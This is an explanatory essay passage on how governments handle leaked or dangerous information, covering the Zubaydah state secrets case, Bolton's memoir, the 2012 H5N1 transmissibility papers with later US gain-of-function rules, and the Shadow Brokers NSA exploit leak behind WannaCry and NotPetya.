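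Polish prosecutors then reopened their investigation. The United States refused to help, so the prosecutors invited his lawyers to send evidence. The lawyers asked a US court for permission to question James Mitchell and John Jessen, the two contractors who had designed the CIA's interrogation programme. The government objected under the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court case if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. A federal appeals court rejected part of the claim. It allowed questions about whether the Polish site existed and what had happened there, because a fact "must first be a 'secret'" to be a state secret.

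The Supreme Court reversed this decision on 3 March 2022. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the main opinion, noted that 12 of the 13 requests for documents mentioned Poland, so almost any answer would confirm or deny that the CIA had run a prison there. Mitchell and Jessen were private citizens, but they had been so central to the programme that he considered a statement from them equivalent to one from the CIA.

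The CIA director had sworn that foreign intelligence services cooperate with the agency because they trust it never to reveal the relationship. If the agency confirmed a site in one country, services elsewhere might be less willing to help. Breyer found this reasonable because an insider's confirmation would leave "virtually no doubt", whereas press reports and foreign judgments left some. He also thought that refusing to confirm or deny itself helped maintain the trust, and that Zubaydah did not greatly need the information, since his own lawyer had told the Court, "We know where Abu Zubaydah was."

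Five justices accepted this reasoning about the secret, and six voted to dismiss the case. Only three joined the passage in which Breyer drew on official acknowledgement, which he called an imperfect analogy. The three-part test therefore remains a rule about requests for records, although the result in this case was similar. Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have dismissed the case without examining the government's reasons, because they thought Zubaydah had little need for the evidence.

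Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was secret but saw no reason to end the case. In 2014, the government had declassified information about the treatment of CIA prisoners. A Senate report that year described their torture using code names such as "Detention Site Blue" in place of locations, and the two contractors had testified in other cases without naming countries. Kagan thought the lawyers could rewrite their questions. Breyer replied that the case's only purpose was to obtain evidence for a Polish investigation. His concern is fair, because an answer sent to Polish prosecutors would point to Poland whatever code name it used. But the prosecutors would be inferring the location, as readers of the Senate report had done, and the CIA had accepted that risk before.

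Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Splinters Over State Secrets Privilege* reproduces the opening of the dissent, in which he wrote that judges should not be "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens". He argued that the government had not shown how acknowledging the site would cause further harm. The events were about two decades old, and The Spokesman-Review quotes him as saying that a secret can "become old news". He would have let the trial judge examine the government's evidence in private. Even if the location was a secret, he would have allowed questions about Zubaydah's treatment that did not mention it. He suspected that dismissing the case would protect no secret, though it would spare the government some embarrassment.

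Gorsuch was right that very little doubt remained about the site. The majority had the better argument about promises, because a promise of silence matters more to an ally if the CIA keeps it after a leak, when keeping it is inconvenient. But nobody tested how much the promise mattered in this case. The Court relied on the CIA director's sworn statement and never asked whether testimony that Polish prosecutors themselves wanted would alarm allies. Under Kagan's approach, the CIA could have kept its promise not to name the country, and the investigation could still have gotten some of its evidence.

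### Bolton's book

John Bolton had signed agreements not to disclose classified information and to submit his writing for review. *United States of America v. John R. Bolton* (2020), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how the review of his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, broke down. He submitted the manuscript in December 2019 and spent four months revising it. On 27 April 2020 the official in charge told him that she no longer thought it contained classified material, but he never received written permission. On 8 June a White House lawyer wrote that the manuscript still contained classified material. By then Bolton had sent it to be printed without telling the government.

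Shortly before the release date of 23 June, the government sued only Bolton, not his publisher, Simon & Schuster. Among other things, it asked the judge to order Bolton to tell the publisher to retrieve and destroy copies that other people already had.

On 20 June 2020, Judge Royce Lamberth refused to block the release of John Bolton's memoir. After reading the government's secret evidence, he believed that Bolton had probably published classified information. But an injunction must prevent irreparable harm, and he thought it was too late to do so. The publisher had shipped more than 200,000 copies in the United States and thousands more abroad, and a CBS reporter had held one while questioning the White House press secretary. Anyone with a copy could put it online. The government argued that an order could at least delay the audiobook, but Lamberth thought any order would be "toothless",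 and he declined to order "a nationwide seizure and destruction of a political memoir".

The Bolton and Zubaydah rulings can be reconciled fairly easily. Lamberth did not find that the information had stopped being classified, and he warned Bolton that he could lose his profits and face prosecution. But the government was asking Lamberth to control hundreds of thousands of books that belonged to other people, whereas in Zubaydah's case it wanted only to keep its own former contractors from answering questions, which a court could easily arrange.

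By giving Lamberth its detailed evidence in secret, the government also avoided some of the damage it had done to itself in the *Progressive* case. Readers learned that the book probably contained classified information, but not where. A few months later, Courthouse News reported that Lamberth had allowed the government's breach-of-contract claim to proceed. The Justice Department dropped it in June 2021.

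### The case for silence

The best argument for refusing to confirm leaked information is that silence protects a secret only if officials are consistent. Suppose newspapers name ten countries as hosts of secret prisons, and three of the reports are true. If officials deny the seven false reports and decline to discuss the others, everyone can identify the three. Officials therefore have to refuse to comment on all ten, even when a denial would be honest and useful. According to Kagan, three presidential administrations had refused to confirm or deny reports about which countries took part in the CIA programme. An exception for widely known facts would be hard to apply, because a court that ruled on whether a report was well enough established would also reveal how reliable it was.

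Allied governments may need the United States not to confirm a leak, even when nobody believes their denials. A foreign minister can ignore a newspaper's account of an insult in a leaked cable, but may have to respond publicly if Washington confirms it. A government that secretly helped the CIA may also face lawsuits, angry voters or retaliation, and an official American statement would give its opponents better evidence.

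Automatically declassifying leaked documents would also reward leakers. A single employee could declassify a document by posting it online, and colleagues could then discuss it freely and fill in the gaps. A foreign intelligence service could do the same with a stolen document. The judges in the *Spycatcher* case held other officers to a lifelong duty of confidence for much the same reason.

These are good reasons to refuse comment and to make officials decide what to declassify, but poor reasons to stop employees from reading what everyone else can read, because an official who reads a leaked cable confirms nothing. The White House's more practical reason was to keep classified files off unclassified networks. If thousands of employees download leaked documents, security staff will find it harder to notice a new leak among them. But this does not justify restricting what someone reads on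 a home computer with no connection to work, and the Air Force did not need to block whole newspapers.

### Known facts in offices and courts

Rules against reading leaked documents most affect the people the government has already decided to trust. A foreign intelligence service could study every published cable, while a US official preparing to meet a foreign diplomat might have had to rely on newspaper summaries. If the government refuses to discuss a leak, the public may also get no authoritative warning about files that are dangerous in themselves, such as the hacking tools later stolen from the National Security Agency.

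The main harm in court is that keeping one fact secret can block evidence about others. Howe thought, in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*, that the Zubaydah ruling could make it easier for the government to use the state secrets privilege. *The State Secrets Sidestep*, a law review article, argues that the Court left the limits of the privilege unclear and that Congress should define them.

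Zubaydah's side was more hopeful. According to Just Security's *The Supreme Court Calls Torture What It Is*, seven justices believed he must be able to question the contractors about his treatment, as long as he did not ask where it happened. That overstates the ruling, since Breyer said only that the Court was not deciding whether a different request might succeed. But the article identifies an odd result. The Polish prosecutor already knew there had been a site in Poland, and when it had opened and closed. He wanted to know what had happened inside. The government had declassified that kind of information in 2014, but he could not get it from the contractors because their answers might have confirmed the location he already knew.

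## The H5N1 bird flu transmissibility papers of 2012

In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave key details out of papers on bird flu. The board reversed its advice three months later, and both journals had published by the end of June 2012. Under the original plan, only scientists and health officials with a good reason would have received the missing details, but nobody had a workable way to choose them or send them the text. The US government has since concentrated on which experiments it funds, so that it can object before there are any results to publish.

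This is a borderline case of suppression after release. The papers were unpublished, but one of the lead scientists had already announced his results at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the work.

### Two studies in ferrets

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mainly infects birds. In 2011 it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. *Between Publishing and Perishing*, an analysis from NTI, a US group that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, explains that the high death rate and the possibility that the virus would change and begin to spread between people made it a priority for research and also made the research dangerous.

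Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, each made viruses derived from H5N1 that could pass between ferrets through the air. Researchers often use ferrets to estimate how influenza would behave in people, though neither study showed that the new viruses would spread between humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

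The two papers showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which scientists had been unsure about, and described how the teams had made it do so. A health minister could use the finding to decide whether to stockpile vaccine. A laboratory would need the details of the work to check whether viruses in the wild were changing in the same way, but those details might also help someone make a dangerous virus on purpose. The American board hoped to release the finding and withhold the details.

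### From Malta to publication

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. MDedge's *US biosecurity board synchs WHO H5N1 flu papers* reported that the board objected mainly to the methods sections. Its members first explained their reasoning publicly at the end of January. The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) reported that they feared someone would misuse the full papers.

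On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind. The moratorium lasted about a year and gave governments time to discuss the research, but it had no effect on results that already existed.

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. Participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, and the teams then revised their manuscripts.

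The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) announced in April that the government agreed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The December advice had therefore held up the details for four to six months.

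### Why redaction failed

The board could only advise. Biology has no equivalent of the Restricted Data category for nuclear weapons. Under a 1985 presidential directive, government-funded basic research was to stay unrestricted unless officials classified it, so in practice a paper was either open or secret. Classifying these papers would have kept them from most of the foreign scientists who needed them, and a Dutch team with no American clearances had written one of them.

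The board wanted to give the public a redacted paper and selected readers the full text. The editors of *Science* said they would cooperate only if the government wrote a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked. To write it, officials had to decide who qualified, who would check them and what would happen if a recipient passed the text on. Many of the most likely applicants worked for governments in countries where H5N1 was common in poultry. An American official would have had to judge whether a laboratory in Egypt or Indonesia could be trusted, and refusing a laboratory might have ended its cooperation on influenza.

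The size of the list mattered too. If *n* people receive a secret text and each has a probability *q* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, then

P(no leak in a year) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of a year without a leak is about 90% with 100 recipients and about 37% with 1,000. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of five years without a leak is less than 1%. A short list is much safer, but it leaves out most of the people who monitor influenza around the world.

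Public-records and export laws made selective sharing harder. A federal agency that held the full text might have had to release it under the Freedom of Information Act, because no exemption clearly covered unclassified science that was dangerous. American export rules generally exempt research results that scientists intend to publish, but that exemption might no longer apply once the details were deliberately held back. Sending them to a foreign health ministry could then require a licence.

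The dispute also concerned several parts of government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, it involved security, science, health, export and international policy.

Finally, too many people already knew the results. Scientists in Malta had heard Fouchier's, and the reviewers, editors and board members who had read the manuscripts were in several countries, with no common legal duty to keep quiet. Other virologists would also have learned from even a well-redacted paper that the experiment worked. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that laboratories around the world would probably consider similar experiments. The redacted papers would have confirmed that an idea was worth pursuing, as the government affidavits about Morland's hydrogen-bomb article had done.

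The board still believed in selective sharing after it reversed its advice. The majority expected other results "in the very near future" that should go only to people with a legitimate need for them, and urged the government to quickly build a secure system for sharing them. The dissenters agreed. Redaction failed in this case partly because the board recommended it before such a system existed.

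### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a stronger, though improvised, legal tool in export licensing. A presentation published by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2021), says that the American debate took the government by surprise and that an export licence seemed to be the only instrument it had. European rules control the export of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses, including dangerous viruses. The government decided that these rules covered a scientific manuscript about such a virus.

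On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, said that another member of the government thought this requirement could be used to prevent publication. This was apparently the first time a European government had required a licence for a scientific paper. The requirement was also a prior restraint, since publishing without permission would have been an offence.

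Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence because he was convinced he did not need one, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) lists possible penalties of up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. The government held a meeting of international experts on 23 April to assess the risks and benefits. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence before the end of the month.

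The licence requirement came too late to keep the details in Europe. Fouchier had sent his original manuscript to an American journal in 2011, and an American advisory board had read it months before Schippers wrote to parliament. The Dutch government could still have blocked publication of the final version, but it had no control over the people abroad who already had the details.

Erasmus went to court to establish that the government should never have required a licence. European rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that this exemption covered his work. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would therefore need permits too. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in 2015, on 22 June according to UNODA and on 15 July according to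 Arms Control Law. The appeal court held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received his licence.

The appeal set aside the only ruling on whether the law required a licence for such a paper, and did not replace it. A Dutch virologist with a similar paper still could not be sure whether one was needed, but knew that the government had once threatened to enforce the law. That uncertainty probably favours the government, because a cautious scientist will apply for a licence rather than risk prison to test the law.

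### The dispute over the reversal

Between December and March the board received revised manuscripts, new information about how the virus was evolving in the field and a classified security briefing. Much of this was not public, so outsiders could not judge whether the new evidence justified the board's reversal. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the board cited new evidence of benefits for surveillance without describing it. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought the members had come to understand the public health implications better.

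The majority gave two main reasons for publication. It thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the viruses described did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also expected the findings to help health agencies monitor the virus, assess its risk and choose strains for vaccines. Withholding the findings might also offend countries whose cooperation the United States needed.

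The six dissenters thought the first reason was factually wrong. They believed Fouchier's modified viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, which was known to be highly lethal in people. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team worked with less virulent strains.

This disagreement was the most important because the majority had said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. If the dissenters were right about what the paper already contained, it did not meet the majority's own condition.

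The dissenters also doubted that the findings would be useful soon. Viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, and focusing too much on the changes seen there could distract health agencies from more important ones. They thought existing surveillance was unlikely to catch a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

On this view the board faced the "disparity of risk" that Judge Warren described in 1979, since it could release a withheld paper later but could never recall a published one. The argument is weaker here than it was for the hydrogen bomb, because people could also die as a result of a delay if the details would help health agencies spot a natural pandemic early. Its strength therefore depends on how soon anyone would use the findings, which the two sides could only guess.

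One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, who directed the University of Minnesota centre that runs CIDRAP's news service, complained that the board had not had a fair chance to decide. In a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, he said he had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes his charge that the meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought the organisers had cared more about getting the government out of its dilemma than about carefully comparing risks and benefits. According to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), he also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless".

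Patterson replied that there had been "no 'right answer'" that the NIH wanted. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that she thought some of his criticisms were based on misunderstandings and pointed out that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

Osterholm's charge is hard to settle because the meeting was closed. The board's account lists security experts among its speakers, along with the authors, journal editors, public health officials and influenza specialists, but it does not show how much time each had or how good the briefing was. The NIH's role was awkward because it had paid for the research and also organised the meeting about whether to publish it. That does not prove bias, but a body with no stake in the research would have been a better choice to run it.

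### What the findings have added to surveillance

The published findings have been most useful for interpreting virus samples. Laboratories can compare the genetic sequence of an influenza virus from a bird, a farm animal or a patient with a list of changes that experiments have linked to infection or spread in mammals. The two papers added to that list, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later compiled an inventory of such changes in H5N1 for laboratories in other countries to use.

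The method had a prominent test from March 2024, when American officials confirmed H5N1 in dairy cattle. The virus spread to herds in many states and infected some farm workers. The CDC examined sequences from cattle and people for known warning signs. Its early reports found no changes that would make the virus much better at attaching to cells in the human nose and throat. This finding and the absence of known spread between people supported the CDC's judgment that the risk to the general public was low.

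It is hard to say how much this judgment depended on the 2012 papers. Scientists had spent many years studying how bird and human influenza viruses attach to different cells, and the CDC's list drew on a large body of work. As the dissenters had pointed out, a virus with a reassuring sequence might also adapt in a way that no laboratory has seen.

The cattle outbreak also supported the dissenters' doubts about early detection. Later genetic analysis suggested that the virus had entered cattle around the end of 2023, a few months before anyone identified it. Veterinarians found it because they were investigating sick cows that were producing less milk. A list of warning signs is of no use until somebody takes a sample, and in this case the sampling came late.

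Critics doubt that such experiments have produced much else. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against them, asks in *Headwinds and harm* (2026) for one example of dangerous gain-of-function research that has helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. "Gain-of-function" is a broad term for experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability, and he objects only to those that make a virus more dangerous. He complains that defenders of the research often blur this distinction.

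His question leaves out surveillance, where the case for the papers is strongest, but the benefit there seems to have been modest. The findings helped officials assess a virus they had already found, which is useful in an outbreak, but they did not provide the early warning that some supporters had hoped for. No publicly known attack or accident of the kind feared in 2011 has been traced to the papers so far.

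### Review before the research starts

The clearest lesson the board drew in March 2012 was that officials should identify dangerous research early, before a manuscript was ready for a journal. On 29 March, the first day of the board's meeting, the government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded work on certain dangerous agents, according to the National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013), a collection of official statements from the dispute. A second policy in 2014 also required research institutions to review such work.

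In October 2014 the White House also paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing proposed experiments before funding them if they were likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. A broader policy issued in 2024 combined these kinds of oversight and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

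President Trump replaced it the day before with an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that institutions had already prepared to follow the 2024 policy and now had to work out what applied. The NIH stopped accepting applications for the prohibited research that week. In June, its *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that it was terminating or suspending existing projects. The order also called for new rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any.

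The rules finally came on 20 July 2026, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would almost certainly be ineligible. Research that only might produce such a result can still receive money, but it has to go through several steps:

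1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it could, the scientist and a review committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they also write a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays within the rules.
3. A single independent review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
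4. If the agency funds the work, the institution checks it at least once a year. A scientist who gets a prohibited result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. This is a much stronger threat than the board's 2011 advice, and it applies while the agency can still say no. Researchers must also consider the risks of the information their work would produce, and their safety plans can include warning a journal before they submit a paper.

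The policy is much weaker once a paper exists. It says only that journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing potentially dangerous work and that editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The board asked in 2012 for a system that would give approved readers details withheld from the public, and there is still none. If a funded project unexpectedly produced an alarming result, officials would face much the same choice as before.

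Earlier review can also stop an experiment, so that nobody learns anything from it, whereas redacting a paper still leaves some people with the full results. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said that the broadly defined categories would hamper responses to infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Other specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also feared that the limits would weaken preparations for future outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, however, called the policy excellent.

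The ban's reach depends on federal money. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must report potentially dangerous work paid for by others, but one that receives none is only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. Most purely computational research can also continue, even if it designs new forms of biological agents. The rules apply once someone proposes to make one in a laboratory. Foreign scientists without American funding are outside the policy.

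Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to tell institutions how to apply the new rules. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the NIH had already flagged would stay paused until the agency issued its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate* (2026), still advised institutions to watch for that guidance and described the flagged projects as paused.

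## The Shadow Brokers leak and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks

On 14 April 2017, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within eleven weeks, attackers had used one of them, EternalBlue, in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most destructive cyberattacks on record. Nobody could recall the files, but Microsoft had already released an update that blocked EternalBlue, so the damage depended largely on how quickly people installed it.

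### What an exploit is worth

Large programs contain flaws, and some of these let an outsider take control of a computer. An exploit is a tool that uses such a flaw. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, which is an update that corrects the flaw. The exploit then stops working on every computer that installs the patch. Before the patch is released, almost every computer that runs the program is open to attack.

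An intelligence agency that reports a flaw therefore gives up its own exploit. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can go on spying, but it leaves its own country's computers exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw or steals the exploit.

EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that lets computers share files. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a syndicated *Washington Post* report based partly on interviews with former NSA employees. One called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". At first, the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target.

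Some officials wondered whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the tool and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

### From the first files to the Windows tools

The Shadow Brokers posted their first files on 13 August 2016 and offered to auction the rest. The first files were mostly tools for attacking firewalls, the devices that guard a network's connection to the internet. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, gives two possible explanations for how the NSA lost the tools. Someone may have broken into a server that the NSA used for attacks, or an employee may have left the tools exposed on a remote computer.

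GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took down the group's page two days later, FedScoop reported. The company told Motherboard that it did not allow the sale of stolen property. The year before, it had left up files stolen from an Italian surveillance company, but nobody was trying to sell those files. The Shadow Brokers might therefore have kept their page if they had given everything away. The removal made little difference, because other file-sharing services still had the tools. WikiLeaks also claimed to have its own copy and promised to publish it, according to Defense One's *Did the NSA Get Hacked?* (2016).

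The group wanted a million bitcoins, then worth about $568 million. Fortune (2016) reported that by the end of October it had received 69 bids totalling just over two bitcoins, or about $1,400. The group's next plan, described in IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons*, was to publish the password to the remaining files once the public had contributed 10,000 bitcoins, but this also failed.

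In January 2017 the group offered a set of Windows tools for direct sale and then announced its retirement. SecurityWeek's *Shadow Brokers “Retire” Awaiting Offer of 10,000 Bitcoins for Cache of Exploits* reported that the group said the work was too risky and brought in too little money. Because the group hoped to sell its most valuable files, it had kept them out of circulation for months, which no takedown had done.

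On 8 April the group released the password, apparently to protest President Trump's missile strike on Syria. Clary (2017), in *The Shadow Brokers Dump NSA Trove, Go Out with a Whimper*, thought the drama might be over. Six days later the group published the Windows exploits, including EternalBlue.

The FBI had meanwhile arrested Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who had taken home a huge amount of classified data. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that his collection included tools identical to the leaked ones. But the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in custody, and nobody has publicly shown that they got the files from him. In 2019, a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for keeping the material, more than two years after the tools became public.

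### A spy group that already had some of the tools

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, had used a version of one of the NSA's tools on 31 March 2016. That was more than four months before the Shadow Brokers' first leak and over a year before they released the Windows exploits. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes the first known attack, on a target in Hong Kong, and another an hour later on an educational institution in Belgium.

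Buckeye used its own exploit, rather than EternalBlue, to install a variant of DoublePulsar, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. The exploit relied on two Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Two other leaked NSA exploits used one of these flaws.

Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools. It thinks the group may have recorded an NSA attack on a network the group was watching and rebuilt the tools from what it captured. Symantec found less support for a break-in at an NSA server or help from an insider. Buckeye never used the software the NSA used to manage its tools, so it probably obtained only a few of them.

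If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, the NSA revealed its attack tools by using them. Dark Reading's *How a Chinese Nation-State Group Reverse-Engineered NSA Attack Tools* comments that victims learn how to attack from the attacks against them. An exploit is only useful if the agency sends it into other people's computers, where a skilled defender may find it. Each use therefore makes it more likely that someone else has it too.

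Keeping the flaws secret still had some value after Buckeye obtained the NSA's tools, because one spy group could do less damage than criminals across the internet. But the NSA could no longer assume that secrecy meant only it could exploit the flaws.

### The warning, the patch and the two attacks

After the first leak in August 2016, the Obama administration decided that the stolen exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should alert the companies affected. The agency eventually told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue. The date of that warning is not public, but Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, seven months after the first leak.

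Microsoft's public statements left the NSA's role unclear. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reported that Microsoft said on the day of the April release that only reporters had contacted it about the published material. That statement does not rule out an earlier warning about the flaws themselves. The NSA did not answer the *Washington Post*'s questions, in keeping with the government's usual refusal to confirm leaks.

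The same day, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed nine leaked exploits that the company had already patched. The March patch had stopped four of them, including EternalBlue, and Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind the other five in 2014 or earlier. Three more did not work on any supported version of Windows.

Attackers put leaked tools on more than 200,000 computers within about two weeks of the leak. WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom, began to spread on 12 May. Its makers, whom investigators have linked to North Korea, had combined EternalBlue with code that spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill-switch"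 that stopped the program from locking more devices.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, striking Ukraine first and then spreading to companies around the world. It also demanded a ransom, but it mainly destroyed data. It used EternalBlue but could also move through a network with passwords taken from an infected computer, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones around it.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage. Estimates for WannaCry go up to about $4 billion. These figures are rough because many victims never publish their losses, and it is hard to tell how much of NotPetya's damage came from the NSA's exploit rather than from stolen passwords.

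### What a month's head start was worth

A simple model shows why the NSA's warning mattered. Suppose that half of the computers still exposed install the patch every *h* days. After *t* days,

Share still exposed = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

With *h* = 30, the dates of the leak and the attacks give these results:

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | 100% |
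| 14 April | Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 49% |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 26% |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 9% |

If Microsoft had first learned of the flaw from the leak and had released a patch the same day, people would have had only 28 days to install it before WannaCry. About 52% of computers would still have been exposed, twice as many as in the table. In practice, Microsoft would also have needed time to write and test the patch.

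The model's estimates for the later dates are too optimistic because they are based on every machine eventually getting the patch. Some never do, because their owners have forgotten them or cannot update them.

### Why two months were not enough

England's National Health Service (NHS) is the best-documented example. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, which run hospitals and some other services. It locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 had problems such as losing access to shared records or shutting down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 general practices.

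The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 people had an urgent cancer referral appointment cancelled, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS bodies reported no cases of harm to patients.

The National Audit Office could not give a total cost for the disruption because the Department of Health did not know it. Nobody had added up the cost of cancelled appointments, staff overtime, outside consultants and restoring data. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, so the whole cost was in lost services and repairs.

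Every infected NHS organisation had computers that lacked the patch or ran a version of Windows too old to receive it. Most of the infected devices were unpatched computers running Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but the department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. All of them had failed, but it could not order them to improve.

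By the evening of 14 May, two days after the WannaCry attack and two months after Microsoft released the patch, only 44% of general practices had installed the necessary updates.

Some machines were much harder to repair. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. It was built into some scanners, and hospitals had to rely on the manufacturers, whose support was often poor, to change the software. A hospital could disconnect such a scanner from its network, but staff might then have to move the results by hand.

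Large trusts were more likely to be infected by WannaCry. Of the 34 infected, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows to maintain. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and official ratings of a trust's leadership, so poor management in general does not fully explain the infections. A more likely explanation is that updates are tedious to install and can interrupt work, while their benefit is invisible unless an attack comes.

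Even without installing the patch, the trusts could have protected themselves by changing the settings of the firewalls between their networks and the internet. This makes their failure harder to excuse, though the firewall option would not have helped a trust that had never read the alerts.

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought that the government's procedure had worked but that nobody senior had told the public how serious this flaw was. In March, a loud warning would have told attackers which of Microsoft's updates to study, but that was no longer a reason for restraint once the exploit was public. The US government did issue an alert, CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), which warned of a possible "critical threat", but it was meant for people who already followed such alerts. The government should have used the four weeks before WannaCry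 to reach everyone else.

### Repair instead of removal

Patching 99% of vulnerable computers prevents most of the harm from a leaked exploit even if every copy survives, whereas removing 99% of the copies achieves very little because an attacker needs only one. Patching doesn't require finding the copies or knowing who holds them, and each repair has some value whatever other people do. It may also protect others, since a program like WannaCry spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable.

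Unlike the revocation of disc keys, which protected only new discs, a patch can protect a computer that someone bought years ago.

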